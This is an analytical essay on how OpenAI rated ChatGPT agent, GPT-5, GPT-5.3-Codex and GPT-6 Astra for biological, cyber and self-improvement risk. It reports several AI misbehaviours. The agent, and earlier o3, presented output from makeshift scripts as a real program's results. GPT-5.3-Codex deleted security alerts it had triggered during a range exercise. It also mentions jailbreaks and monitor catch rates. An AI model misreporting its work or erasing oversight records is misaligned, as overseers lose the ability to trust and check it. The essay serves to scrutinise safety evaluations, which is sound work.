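OpenAI also tested whether the agent helped novices, a test it had not reported for o1, deep research or o3. A vendor recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering fields other than biology. They practised with the agent for at least a day and then took two one-hour quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about a known biological threat. They could use search engines but no language model for one quiz, and the agent for the other.

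| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| First threat | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Second threat | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

If we treat the groups as independent, the agent raised scores on the first quiz by about 6 points, with a 95% range from a loss of 3 to a gain of 15. On the second, it lowered them by about 1 point, with a range from a loss of 13 to a gain of 11.

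OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations, or about 14 to 16 points on these quizzes. It then tested whether the effect was larger than that and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Because the test was one-sided, values so close to 1 mean that scores like these would be surprising if the effect were really that large. A large effect is therefore unlikely, though a moderate one is quite possible on the first quiz.

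This is still very weak evidence about whether the agent was High, because the participants used a pre-release version of the product. If the agent didn't help them much, it may have lacked the knowledge or declined to share it. OpenAI rightly presents the study as a test of its safeguards. Testing the agent's capability required a "helpful-only" version, one trained to answer even dangerous requests. OpenAI had given such a version to novices when it tested GPT-4o, and it gave one to experts this time. If it had also given one to the contractors, it could have measured fairly directly how much knowledge the agent adds for the people the threshold is about.

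### What the experts found

Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only agent. They thought it answered questions about protocols and troubleshooting roughly as well as a specialist would. It was less reliable at tasks that required it to act, such as using biological design software, partly because of technical glitches.

The experts expected ChatGPT agent to help graduate students and researchers from other fields the most, because these people already have laboratory experience and judgment. An undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skills, and the agent made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. That undergraduate closely fits the 2025 framework's definition of a novice. Taken literally, this part of the experts' findings points to a rating below High. But they also said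 the real threat comes from a resourceful novice who is willing to persist, and OpenAI doesn't say how many such novices would succeed.

The best evidence that the agent could do something new came from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group. Eight of its staff tested the helpful-only agent and found it roughly level with o3, except on tasks that benefit from gathering and analysing many sources, where it did better. They thought this gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

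SecureBio tested the agent on ten questions from World-Class Biology, a set that only a few scientists could answer. It chose questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually gets wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs. If the agent had only o3's 15% chance on each question, it would still get four or more right about 5% of the time. Choosing questions that o3 usually fails also favours the agent, since some of o3's failures may have been bad luck. The result therefore suggests that the agent is better than o3 but gives a poor estimate of how much better.

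Other results were mixed:

- On the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent answered the ten control questions and failed the 15 hard ones, much as o3 did.
- On two unpublished tests of practical biology, it scored below o3. The product seems to have changed during testing, so that the agent answered after about 15 seconds of reasoning without using its tools. This tells us very little about its ability.
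- In a simulated exercise about obtaining a pathogen, it was partly successful and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models.
- When it couldn't run a biological design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same kind of thing.

Two virologists from SecureBio also spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent. They found it better than earlier models at citing obscure publications and handling several connected requests at once. All of this comes from OpenAI's summary. SecureBio published the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, its own account of testing a later model.

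Specialists from Signature Science, who had tested o1 and deep research, rated none of their conversations with the agent Critical. This result doesn't show whether the agent meets the High threshold, because novel threats now count only towards Critical.

### What changed between o3 and the agent

The one reason OpenAI gives for its decision is that it had seen an "incremental improvement" over models that were already on the cusp of High. It argues that each recent improvement might look minor by itself, but that together they can move a model past the threshold.

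This argument is a sensible answer to a real problem. If OpenAI only asked whether each new model was much more dangerous than the last, its models could go from harmless to very dangerous without the answer ever being yes. But the argument shows only that OpenAI had to start treating models as High at some point. It doesn't show why it should start with the agent, when o3 had improved on deep research by at least as much on the tests they shared.

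The new tools may partly explain the High designation. SecureBio found the agent better where it could use them, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that software for planning and calling tools can make a system more capable than the bare model. But OpenAI doesn't cite the tools in its reasons for the designation, and its own experts found the agent weaker at tasks that required action. The role of outside opinion is also an inference, since OpenAI includes the experts' findings in its assessment but doesn't say whether they decided the designation.

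Another possibility is that OpenAI was willing to call a model High because it had finally built the safeguards. A month before the launch, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company expected this of "some of the successors" of o3, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI also said it had already put early versions of its protections on o3 and used the experience to fix problems in its review process.

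Most of the work was done by July, so a High designation would require much less additional work from OpenAI than in April. That makes readiness a plausible influence on the agent's rating, but OpenAI doesn't give it as a reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5* card, from the following month, gives "organizational readiness" as the main reason for treating that model as High.

The clearest change is in the burden of proof. OpenAI had no conclusive evidence that either model was High, but it concluded in April that o3 wasn't and treated the agent as High in July. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, explained on launch day that a model counts as High if it could significantly lower the barriers to biological misuse, "even if risk isn't certain". In June, the company had conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

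OpenAI more likely changed its standard between o3 and ChatGPT agent than applied the same standard to stronger evidence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose OpenAI thought there was a 30% chance that o3 met the threshold and a 40% chance that the agent did. If a model counts as High only when it probably meets the threshold, neither model is High. If it counts as High unless the chance is below 10%, both are. A single rule would separate them only if its cut-off fell between 30% and 40%, and OpenAI has never published a rule that precise.

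The card supports two explanations for the High rating, a small improvement and a new burden of proof, and the second was the main reason. The new standard is better for a risk this severe. But OpenAI didn't go back and apply it to o3, which it had still described as below High in June.

### Public explanations and criticisms

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision in stronger terms than the card did. Barak wrote that in 2024 models may have provided only information people could find by searching, but that this was "definitely not true today". Barak couldn't say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause biological harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections, as Nolan reports in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025).

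Barak also explained that biology is a special case because materials are less of a barrier for biological weapons than for nuclear or radiological ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills. An AI agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to a specialist's.

The experts' findings support the claim about knowledge, but they don't show that the agent could make up for missing laboratory skills, which OpenAI had treated as the decisive barrier for o1. Later evidence shows roughly the same split between knowledge and laboratory skill. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical review of a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 5% on computer-based biology tasks without language models and 17% with them. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, access to models gave novices no clear advantage.

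That trial doesn't show that OpenAI was too cautious, because it was small and OpenAI didn't have its result in July 2025. A precaution can also be right even if the danger turns out not to be real.

Nikki Teran of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran presented the High classification "even without definitive evidence of risk" as a model for other developers, but still wanted to know how well the protections would resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and how quickly OpenAI would catch people trying to misuse the system.

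OpenAI's tests give only partial evidence of how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, methods that work across many dangerous requests, and OpenAI patched them all. One of OpenAI's monitors caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test. Heidecke had told Axios that "near perfection" was necessary, but the test measured only this monitor, which is one of several layers of protection.

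Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* also gave the company credit, but objected that the public was relying on the "good graces of AI companies" for such precautions. The same newsletter notes that a government institute had found those seven attacks before release, which partly answers the objection. But OpenAI gave the institute access voluntarily, and it decided for itself whether the agent was High.

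Stein-Perlman agreed that the agent might have dangerous capabilities, but repeated the objection that OpenAI had never ruled them out in o3. The system card doesn't address this objection. The best reply is that o3 already had early versions of the protections, so rating the two models differently mattered less in practice than it seems to. But OpenAI added those protections to o3 voluntarily, whereas its framework requires them for a High model, along with a review of whether they are sufficient.

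Another objection is that OpenAI was worrying about the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models will help people with some expertise before they help novices, so the danger will already be well advanced by the time novices benefit. The members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, were not novices, and neither was whoever sent the American anthrax letters in 2001. The seven experts' view that graduate students would gain the most fits this argument.

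OpenAI's account of how someone might misuse ChatGPT agent includes experts who want help with known threats. OpenAI says it addressed that danger before launch, although the High threshold covers only novices. The safeguards therefore cover more than the threshold that triggers them. But the High threshold would not require OpenAI to safeguard against a future model that helped experts a great deal and novices very little.

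### Cybersecurity

OpenAI concluded that the agent was below High in cybersecurity because its results were comparable to o3's. OpenAI had replaced much of its capture-the-flag challenge set with newer, harder challenges, on which models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower, so it ran o3 and o4-mini again. With 12 attempts at each challenge, the agent did slightly better than those models on the college challenges and slightly worse on the high-school and professional ones.

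On the two simulated networks, or cyber ranges, the agent failed unless it received part of the code for the attack. Unaided on the smaller range, it got slightly further than o3 but not as far as o4-mini. On the larger one, it found a username for the web server more often than the other models, though OpenAI thinks it was probably guessing.

The argument is that the agent is below High in hacking because o3 was below High and the agent is no better at hacking than o3. If o3's rating was wrong, this conclusion may be wrong too. The argument is also weaker because OpenAI relied on results without browsing. In biology, the agent's advantage over o3 came mainly from finding and combining sources. Testing without browsing removed much of what made these two closely related models different. OpenAI also reported no outside test of the agent's hacking ability, although it had reported one for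 o3.

The results on the ranges still make the verdict fairly convincing, because the agent couldn't break in even with a rough plan. Browsing might have helped it find a published method, but it had failed by a wide margin on the larger range.

### Self-improvement

OpenAI gives a less complete argument about self-improvement, writing only that the agent "does not demonstrate improved performance" on the relevant software and research tasks. That part of the card doesn't state that the agent is below High, so readers have to supply the premise that o3 was below High.

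OpenAI had dropped the coding interview questions because models were already getting nearly all of them right. The agent did about as well as earlier models on the multiple-choice interview questions. On PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published AI research, the agent scored about the same as o3, with or without browsing. OpenAI used ten of the 20 papers this time. It also tested the agent on fixing software bugs and making changes to OpenAI's own code, but showed those scores only in charts. OpenAI did not include SWE-Lancer, the set of freelance jobs it had used for o3.

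As with o3, none of these tests measures how much the model helps OpenAI's researchers. The verdict is probably right, because o3 seemed far from doing research that takes months. But the model's being no better than o3 is good evidence for the verdict only if you already accept o3's rating.

### Why only biology got the benefit of the doubt

OpenAI doesn't explain why it took a precaution in biology but not in the other two categories. The agent scored about the same as o3 on the automated tests in all three. If similar scores were enough to keep the agent below High in cybersecurity, they can't be the reason it was treated as High in biology.

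The best justification is that o3 was already much closer to the High threshold in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI had twice warned that its models were on the cusp of reaching the biology threshold, and it had no biological test that a dangerous model would pass and the agent clearly failed. In cybersecurity, the cyber ranges were such a test. A small improvement in the model, or a small error in the tests, could therefore change the biology rating much more easily than the cybersecurity one. Self-improvement also lacked such a clear test, but the agent still seemed far from being able to do an engineer's job.

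The difference in safeguards may have mattered too. OpenAI had spent more than a year preparing protections for biology, and this card describes nothing comparable for cybersecurity. That would be a reason of convenience, and there is no direct evidence that it influenced the decision. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 August update* (2026) treats two models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, though still not in self-improvement.

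## Why was GPT-5 treated as High in biology but not in cybersecurity or self-improvement?

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. It consists of several models and a router that chooses between them. The ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mainly concern gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model that succeeded o3. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology as a precaution and judged it below High in cybersecurity and self-improvement.

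OpenAI had given ChatGPT agent the same three ratings in July. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 scored about the same as o3 in biology and cybersecurity and modestly better in self-improvement. OpenAI had judged o3 below High in all three, so higher scores can't explain why it rated GPT-5 High only in biology.

### Biology

OpenAI used its four usual sets of written questions, with a harder version of the virology set, and added a new one called TroubleshootingBench.

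| Test | GPT-5's result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | Could bring together information at all five stages, without safety training | Not given |
| Virology troubleshooting, harder version | Above the median expert, like every model tested | Median expert 22.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Below the median expert and below ChatGPT agent | Median expert 42%, consensus 54% |
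| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Between 63% and 80%, below o3 | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Highest of all models, one percentage point above o3 | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% |

For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several of its steps. They then wrote three questions per procedure, each describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. A model can't look up the answers, which makes this a better test of practical knowledge than ProtocolQA. But GPT-5's lead over o3 is one or two questions out of 156.

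OpenAI also published an indicative threshold for this test, which it hadn't done for any of o3's tests. The threshold was 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among the 12 experts who took the test. But OpenAI doesn't say in the text whether GPT-5 passed it, and doesn't mention it when explaining the rating.

SecureBio also found GPT-5 similar to o3. On its five sets of written questions, GPT-5 did better than o3 on two and worse on three, never by more than five points. Both models scored far above human experts on the three sets that had a human comparison. Some of the scores may be too low, because the helpful-only version, which should show what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, scored 11 points lower than the ordinary version on questions about human pathogens. Refusals can't explain that gap, so the training that removed them may have made the model less capable.

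The evidence that OpenAI's models had reached High was therefore no stronger in August than in July. OpenAI again wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" and that the model "remains on the cusp". For ChatGPT agent, it had argued that a series of small improvements could add up to High. GPT-5 added hardly any improvement, and OpenAI instead said it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates".

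That is a good reason to keep the safeguards running. OpenAI had just put them in place for ChatGPT agent, and it would have made little sense to drop them for a similar model three weeks later and bring them back after the next update. But it doesn't show that GPT-5 can help a novice make a weapon, so the High rating isn't evidence that it can.

### Cybersecurity

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, and it didn't improve on earlier models. ChatGPT agent was still the best at the college level and o3 at the professional level.

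OpenAI had also expanded its set of cyber ranges from two to five. These are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. Each model had 30 attempts at each range with only a goal and a login key, and further attempts with a rough plan of the attack. GPT-5 completed none of the ranges without the plan, but occasionally completed two of the four easier ones with it.

Zero successes in a small number of attempts can mislead, as ChatGPT agent's results show. In July, the agent failed all 16 attempts at one of the easier ranges, but this time it succeeded once in 30. If its true success rate was one in 30, it would fail all 16 attempts 58% of the time. So GPT-5's failures show that it couldn't complete the ranges often, but they don't rule out occasional success.

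The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than GPT-5. It completed that same easy range twice in 30 attempts without the plan, which gives an attacker who tries 12 times about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. With the plan, it was also the first model to break into the simulated online shop, the hardest of the five ranges. OpenAI says this is likely because GPT-5's attempts were typically shorter. If so, GPT-5 failed partly because it stopped too soon, and someone misusing it could tell it to keep going. OpenAI doesn't report trying that.

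OpenAI concluded that the smaller model's results "do not meet the bar for establishing significant cyber risk". It argued that the range the model completed without a plan requires little planning or deep skill, and that the model needed substantial help with the others. The verdict relied mostly on the model's failure to chain the steps of an attack together without help. The realism of the targets mattered less, although it affects how much the failures prove. OpenAI acknowledged in November that these networks are undefended and less cluttered than real ones. As with o3, failing on such easy targets is strong evidence that a model can't automate whole attacks on well-defended ones.

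A model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. The best evidence on this came from Pattern Labs, the security company that had also tested o3. *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities*, published under the company's new name, Irregular, explains that OpenAI asked the company to test the model on its own internal set of challenges.

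GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It succeeded 35% of the time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 29% for o3. It also solved several challenges that o3 had failed. In one, a simulated network of four machines, it tried a direct attack, abandoned it, worked out from log files how the machines communicated, and got the secret by impersonating one of them. The testers had not given it a plan. So GPT-5 could sometimes carry out the kind of multi-step attack it had failed at on OpenAI's ranges.

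Pattern Labs still concluded that GPT-5 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help, because it solved none of the four hard challenges. Four failures are weak evidence for this, since even a model that could solve half of all such challenges would fail four in a row about 6% of the time. By November the company had a larger set, and GPT-5 had solved 1 of 6 hard challenges and 11 of 17 medium ones. One success on a hard challenge doesn't make GPT-5 High, but it means the earlier finding that GPT-5 "did not solve any" no longer held.

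Within eight days, another security company, XBOW, disagreed with OpenAI's assessment. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, report that GPT-5 performed as OpenAI had described when used by itself, but doubled the performance of XBOW's hacking agent when they built it into XBOW's platform. XBOW sells that platform, so it has an interest in the result, but the claim is plausible. If it's right, OpenAI found GPT-5 "comparable to o3" partly because of the software it used for testing.

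I would put the August verdict at "probably right": well supported for automating whole attacks, and less so for finding and exploiting flaws.

### From 27% to 76% in fifteen weeks

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76% in November. These are probably the professional challenges, since those are the ones OpenAI reported for the newer model.

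The cyber range results changed as much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) compares four models on the four ranges kept from August, giving each a pass or a fail based on 16 attempts.

| Range | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining higher access rights on a small network | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Setting up a channel to control an isolated machine | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
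| Exploiting a web server to get cloud login details | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Online shop | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Codex-Max also passed two of four new ranges. It partly solved a third through a mistake in the setup and failed the most sophisticated one.

OpenAI nevertheless judged Codex-Max below High. It now said that excelling on its cybersecurity tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for High, and argued that the model made too many mistakes when it had only one attempt to find and exploit flaws in web applications. But OpenAI could no longer use its best evidence for the August verdict, which was that GPT-5 couldn't get through a simple network by itself. Codex-Max was released fifteen weeks after GPT-5.

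It isn't clear how much of the rise came from a more capable model. OpenAI trained Codex-Max to summarise its work when its working memory fills up and then carry on, and tested it with up to ten times as much text as that memory holds. OpenAI credits this for much of the improvement, because hacking involves trying many paths and reading long outputs. Irregular made little use of the feature and found Codex-Max about as good as GPT-5 or slightly worse. In its tests, Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones.

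An attacker benefits whether the ability is built into the model or added with outside software. The question for the August verdict is therefore whether someone could have given GPT-5 a similar ability with, for instance, a program that saved its notes and restarted it. OpenAI reports no test of this, and the XBOW result is a reason to run one.

### Should the verdict have carried a margin?

A verdict about GPT-5 should take later developments into account, even though OpenAI tests each new frontier model before release and could argue that the verdict only has to be true of GPT-5. People keep using a model for months while the tools around it improve. Safeguards also take time to build, so OpenAI says in its framework that it will start work on them once a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

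METR, which tested GPT-5 for its ability to act alone and speed up AI research, did include a margin, judging that its reassuring conclusions would probably hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. In November, METR made the margin more explicit for Codex-Max. An aggressive projection of its own trend gave a worst case of tasks lasting about 13 hours by April 2026, and METR judged that even the ability to do 20-hour tasks would be too little for the dangers it was considering. It added that it couldn't rule out a break in the trend.

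That caveat matters for cybersecurity. Between GPT-5 and Codex-Max, METR's estimate of the length of task a model can complete half the time rose by only 18%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes, while the score on OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests nearly tripled. A margin for cybersecurity based on general progress would have been much too small.

Judging by OpenAI's later decisions, a three-month margin would not have changed the August decision, because Codex-Max was still below High. OpenAI also kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High in December. A six-month margin would have changed the August decision, because in February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it could not rule High out. Exactly a year after publishing GPT-5's ratings, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, a model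 it was still developing.

The possibility that a different model might be High in cybersecurity the following February did not justify rating GPT-5 High in August. It would have been better to publish a forecast beside the rating, as OpenAI had done for biology in February 2025, when it warned that its models were close to the High threshold. OpenAI gave no such warning about cybersecurity until November, when it wrote that it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. In December it said it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High.

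### Self-improvement

GPT-5 scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models at fixing software bugs, making changes to OpenAI's own code and reproducing AI research papers. ChatGPT agent still did better on freelance software jobs and on Kaggle competitions, winning medals in 9% of the latter. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about two and a quarter hours, up from an hour and a half for o3. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster.

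OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 "did not meet our High thresholds". The threshold here requires a model to be as useful to researchers as a mid-career engineer assistant. To conclude from GPT-5's test scores that it was less useful than that, OpenAI has to assume that a model that met the threshold would score much higher.

In the test with the most striking result, OpenAI asked models to find the causes of 20 problems that had each delayed one of its major projects by at least a day, such as a training run that behaved strangely. GPT-5 got the highest score, 2%. This doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse than the assistant described in the threshold, because OpenAI gives no score for a good mid-career engineer working alone. Each problem had taken a team at OpenAI more than a day, so such an engineer might not solve many of them either.

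The other tests have the opposite weakness. GPT-5 set new highs at fixing bugs and making specified changes to code, which an assistant would presumably do well. As with o3, its remaining failures on these tasks don't settle how useful it was overall, because it might have saved researchers enough time on the tasks it could do.

METR's conclusion doesn't show that GPT-5 is below OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, because METR's standard is much higher. OpenAI's High threshold is equivalent to giving each researcher a human assistant, which wouldn't produce the tenfold speed-up METR uses as its standard. Even the framework's Critical threshold corresponds to roughly a fivefold speed-up, so a model could in principle be High, or Critical, and still fall below METR's threshold.

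An experiment that METR ran in early 2025 is more relevant. AI tools gave experienced open-source developers little or no gain in productivity, even though models could already complete many hour-long tasks in METR's benchmarks. The experiment used older models and didn't involve OpenAI's staff, but it measured the effect on productivity, which is what matters here, and it suggests that test scores exaggerate how much a model helps. This is the main reason I think GPT-5 was below High.

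### Three standards of proof

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology although it lacked proof that the model had reached the threshold. It reversed the burden of proof in cybersecurity, keeping the model below High because the results fell short of "establishing" significant risk. In self-improvement, too, a model stayed below High until its scores showed otherwise.

If OpenAI had used its cybersecurity standard in biology, GPT-5 would have been rated below High, as o3 was. Using the biology standard in cybersecurity might not have changed the result. GPT-5's failures on simple networks nearly rule out automated attacks on hardened targets, but its results on four hard challenges are far from ruling out useful discovery of flaws. Under the biology standard, the self-improvement verdict would have been the hardest to defend, because OpenAI had no test that GPT-5 clearly failed and a High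 model would clearly pass.

OpenAI also tested for biological risk more thoroughly. It ran the biology tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that uses more computing power to answer, because GPT-5 was near the threshold and the extra power might raise its scores. It reported no gpt-5-thinking-pro results for cybersecurity or self-improvement, even though its framework calls for testing at the most capable settings.

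There are decent reasons to demand less proof of danger in biology. A released pathogen can't be recalled, and OpenAI points out that attack and defence often look very similar in cybersecurity, so restrictions there also hinder people fixing flaws. But the framework has one rule for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, with no exception for biology. If OpenAI thinks different risks deserve different standards of proof, it should write those standards down.

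The extra safeguards that a High rating requires don't explain the pattern either. Under the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity requires new protections against misuse and against the model's own misbehaviour during large-scale internal use. A High rating in self-improvement requires only strong security controls, which GPT-5's biology rating already required. OpenAI still didn't treat GPT-5 as High in self-improvement as a precaution, as it had in biology, though doing so would have taken almost no extra work.

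## What does OpenAI do when it cannot rule a capability out?

OpenAI rated GPT-5 by two rules. In cybersecurity it followed a permissive rule, under which it releases the model without special safeguards unless the evidence shows that the model is High. In biology it followed a precautionary rule, under which it applies the safeguards unless the evidence shows that the model is below High. The rules lead to different decisions only when the tests are inconclusive.

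If a company tests badly and finds nothing, the permissive rule lets it release its model freely. Under the precautionary rule, the company has to pay for safeguards because it can't show that its model is below High, and better tests might save it that expense.

When OpenAI writes that it "cannot rule out" High, it is describing its evidence, not the model. It could truthfully write this about a model it had never tested. The statement can also become true without any change to the model, for instance if OpenAI discovers that some of the problems the model failed were impossible to solve. Usually, OpenAI writes it because a model has reached the score expected of a High model. That removes the reason for thinking the model is below High, but a weaker model might have got the same score.

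### When precaution pays

Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold for a dangerous capability, and L the expected harm if it has and there are no safeguards. Let r be the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and c the burden they impose, including the legitimate work they hinder. Safeguards are worthwhile when p is greater than c/(rL).

The expected loss is pL without safeguards and p(1 − r)L + c with them. Safeguards therefore reduce the expected loss when p > c/(rL).

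Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 1,000, r is 0.5 and c is 20. Safeguards then lower the expected loss whenever p is above 4%. If OpenAI added safeguards only when High was more likely than not, it would add none to a model with a 40% chance of being High. The expected loss from releasing that model would be 400, compared with 220 with safeguards.

"Cannot rule out" then means, more exactly, that p is still above c/(rL) after testing. If there is a 20% chance that a model is High before testing, a low score on a test that misses one High model in ten cuts that chance to about 2.4%, which would let OpenAI skip the safeguards. If the test misses half of the High models, a low score still leaves a chance of about 11%, and OpenAI would need the safeguards.

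The formula also shows how different standards of proof could be consistent. Cybersecurity safeguards hinder people who are fixing flaws, so c might be 100 there instead of 20, which would raise the cut-off from 4% to 20%. Once the safeguards exist, c falls. If c is only 5 for keeping them on for the next model, the cut-off is 1%, which is a respectable reason for OpenAI to have kept GPT-5 at High for "organizational readiness".

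But the formula only compares releasing a model with safeguards to releasing it without them, and leaves out not releasing it at all. With the original numbers and a 50% chance that the model is over the threshold, safeguards still leave an expected loss of 270. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much good the model does, and no rule about the burden of proof can settle it. For Critical models, where L is much larger, this is the more important question.

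### The first High rating in cybersecurity

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could be High in cybersecurity. This meant getting safeguards ready rather than applying the precautionary rule, since OpenAI still rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High that month.

The December statement also described High differently from the framework. According to OpenAI, a High model could develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" (a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about). That is closer to the framework's definition of Critical. A model could also be High if it could "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions. The framework requires a High model to automate them, which seems harder.

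The rule changed on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched each skill to a test and set a pass mark, which it calls a "canary threshold". It considered passing all the tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, as it had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

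GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional capture-the-flag challenges, but it got through 12 of 15 scenarios on the simulated networks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, where a model has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

The small difference on CVE-Bench may have mattered most. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High on consistency, which it uses CVE-Bench to measure. If that difference decided the rating, the pass mark lay between the two models' scores of 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI didn't publish the pass mark, and it may have had other evidence about consistency.

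The simulated networks are better evidence of a change. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned, and break in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the necessary memory addresses. In another, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many security alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to get into the system that stored the alerts, and deleted them. OpenAI hadn't intended that to be possible and fixed the flaw.

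Irregular tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of attacks that take many stages to plan and carry out, and the model solved none of them. Under the permissive rule, this result would have been a decent argument for rating the model below High. OpenAI treated it as High anyway, which is the clearest sign that the burden of proof in cybersecurity had moved.

OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain the model had these capabilities, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly described it more simply as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). This confusion misleads anyone who uses the ratings to follow what AI can do, but it doesn't weaken the safeguards, though critics had other reasons to dispute whether those were complete.

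By May, OpenAI was applying the precautionary rule to GPT-5.5 Instant, a model that answers quickly with little reasoning. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because of its scores at the highest reasoning effort, although it released the model at a low one. Even at the highest effort, the model did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking, the reasoning version. In July, OpenAI extended the same treatment to a whole family of models, including the cheapest, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

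### How Astra came to be rated Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

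The benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) could not have settled the matter. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model must turn a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript into a working attack. But OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of these flaws from training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one, and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, and also found and used two unreported flaws.

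The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts were allowed to stop the model for safety and check its results, but not to suggest ideas or steer it. This matters because in most AI-assisted work of this kind, a human researcher tells the model where to look and redirects it when it gets stuck.

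Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and after 29 hours had combined them into an attack that took control outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then noticed this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found unknown flaws in the core of a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account, all in less than 12 hours.

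These results moved OpenAI from "cannot rule out" to "reached" because they showed the model doing what the threshold describes. If the model had only passed tests easier than the real task, OpenAI would have had to guess whether it could do the real task.

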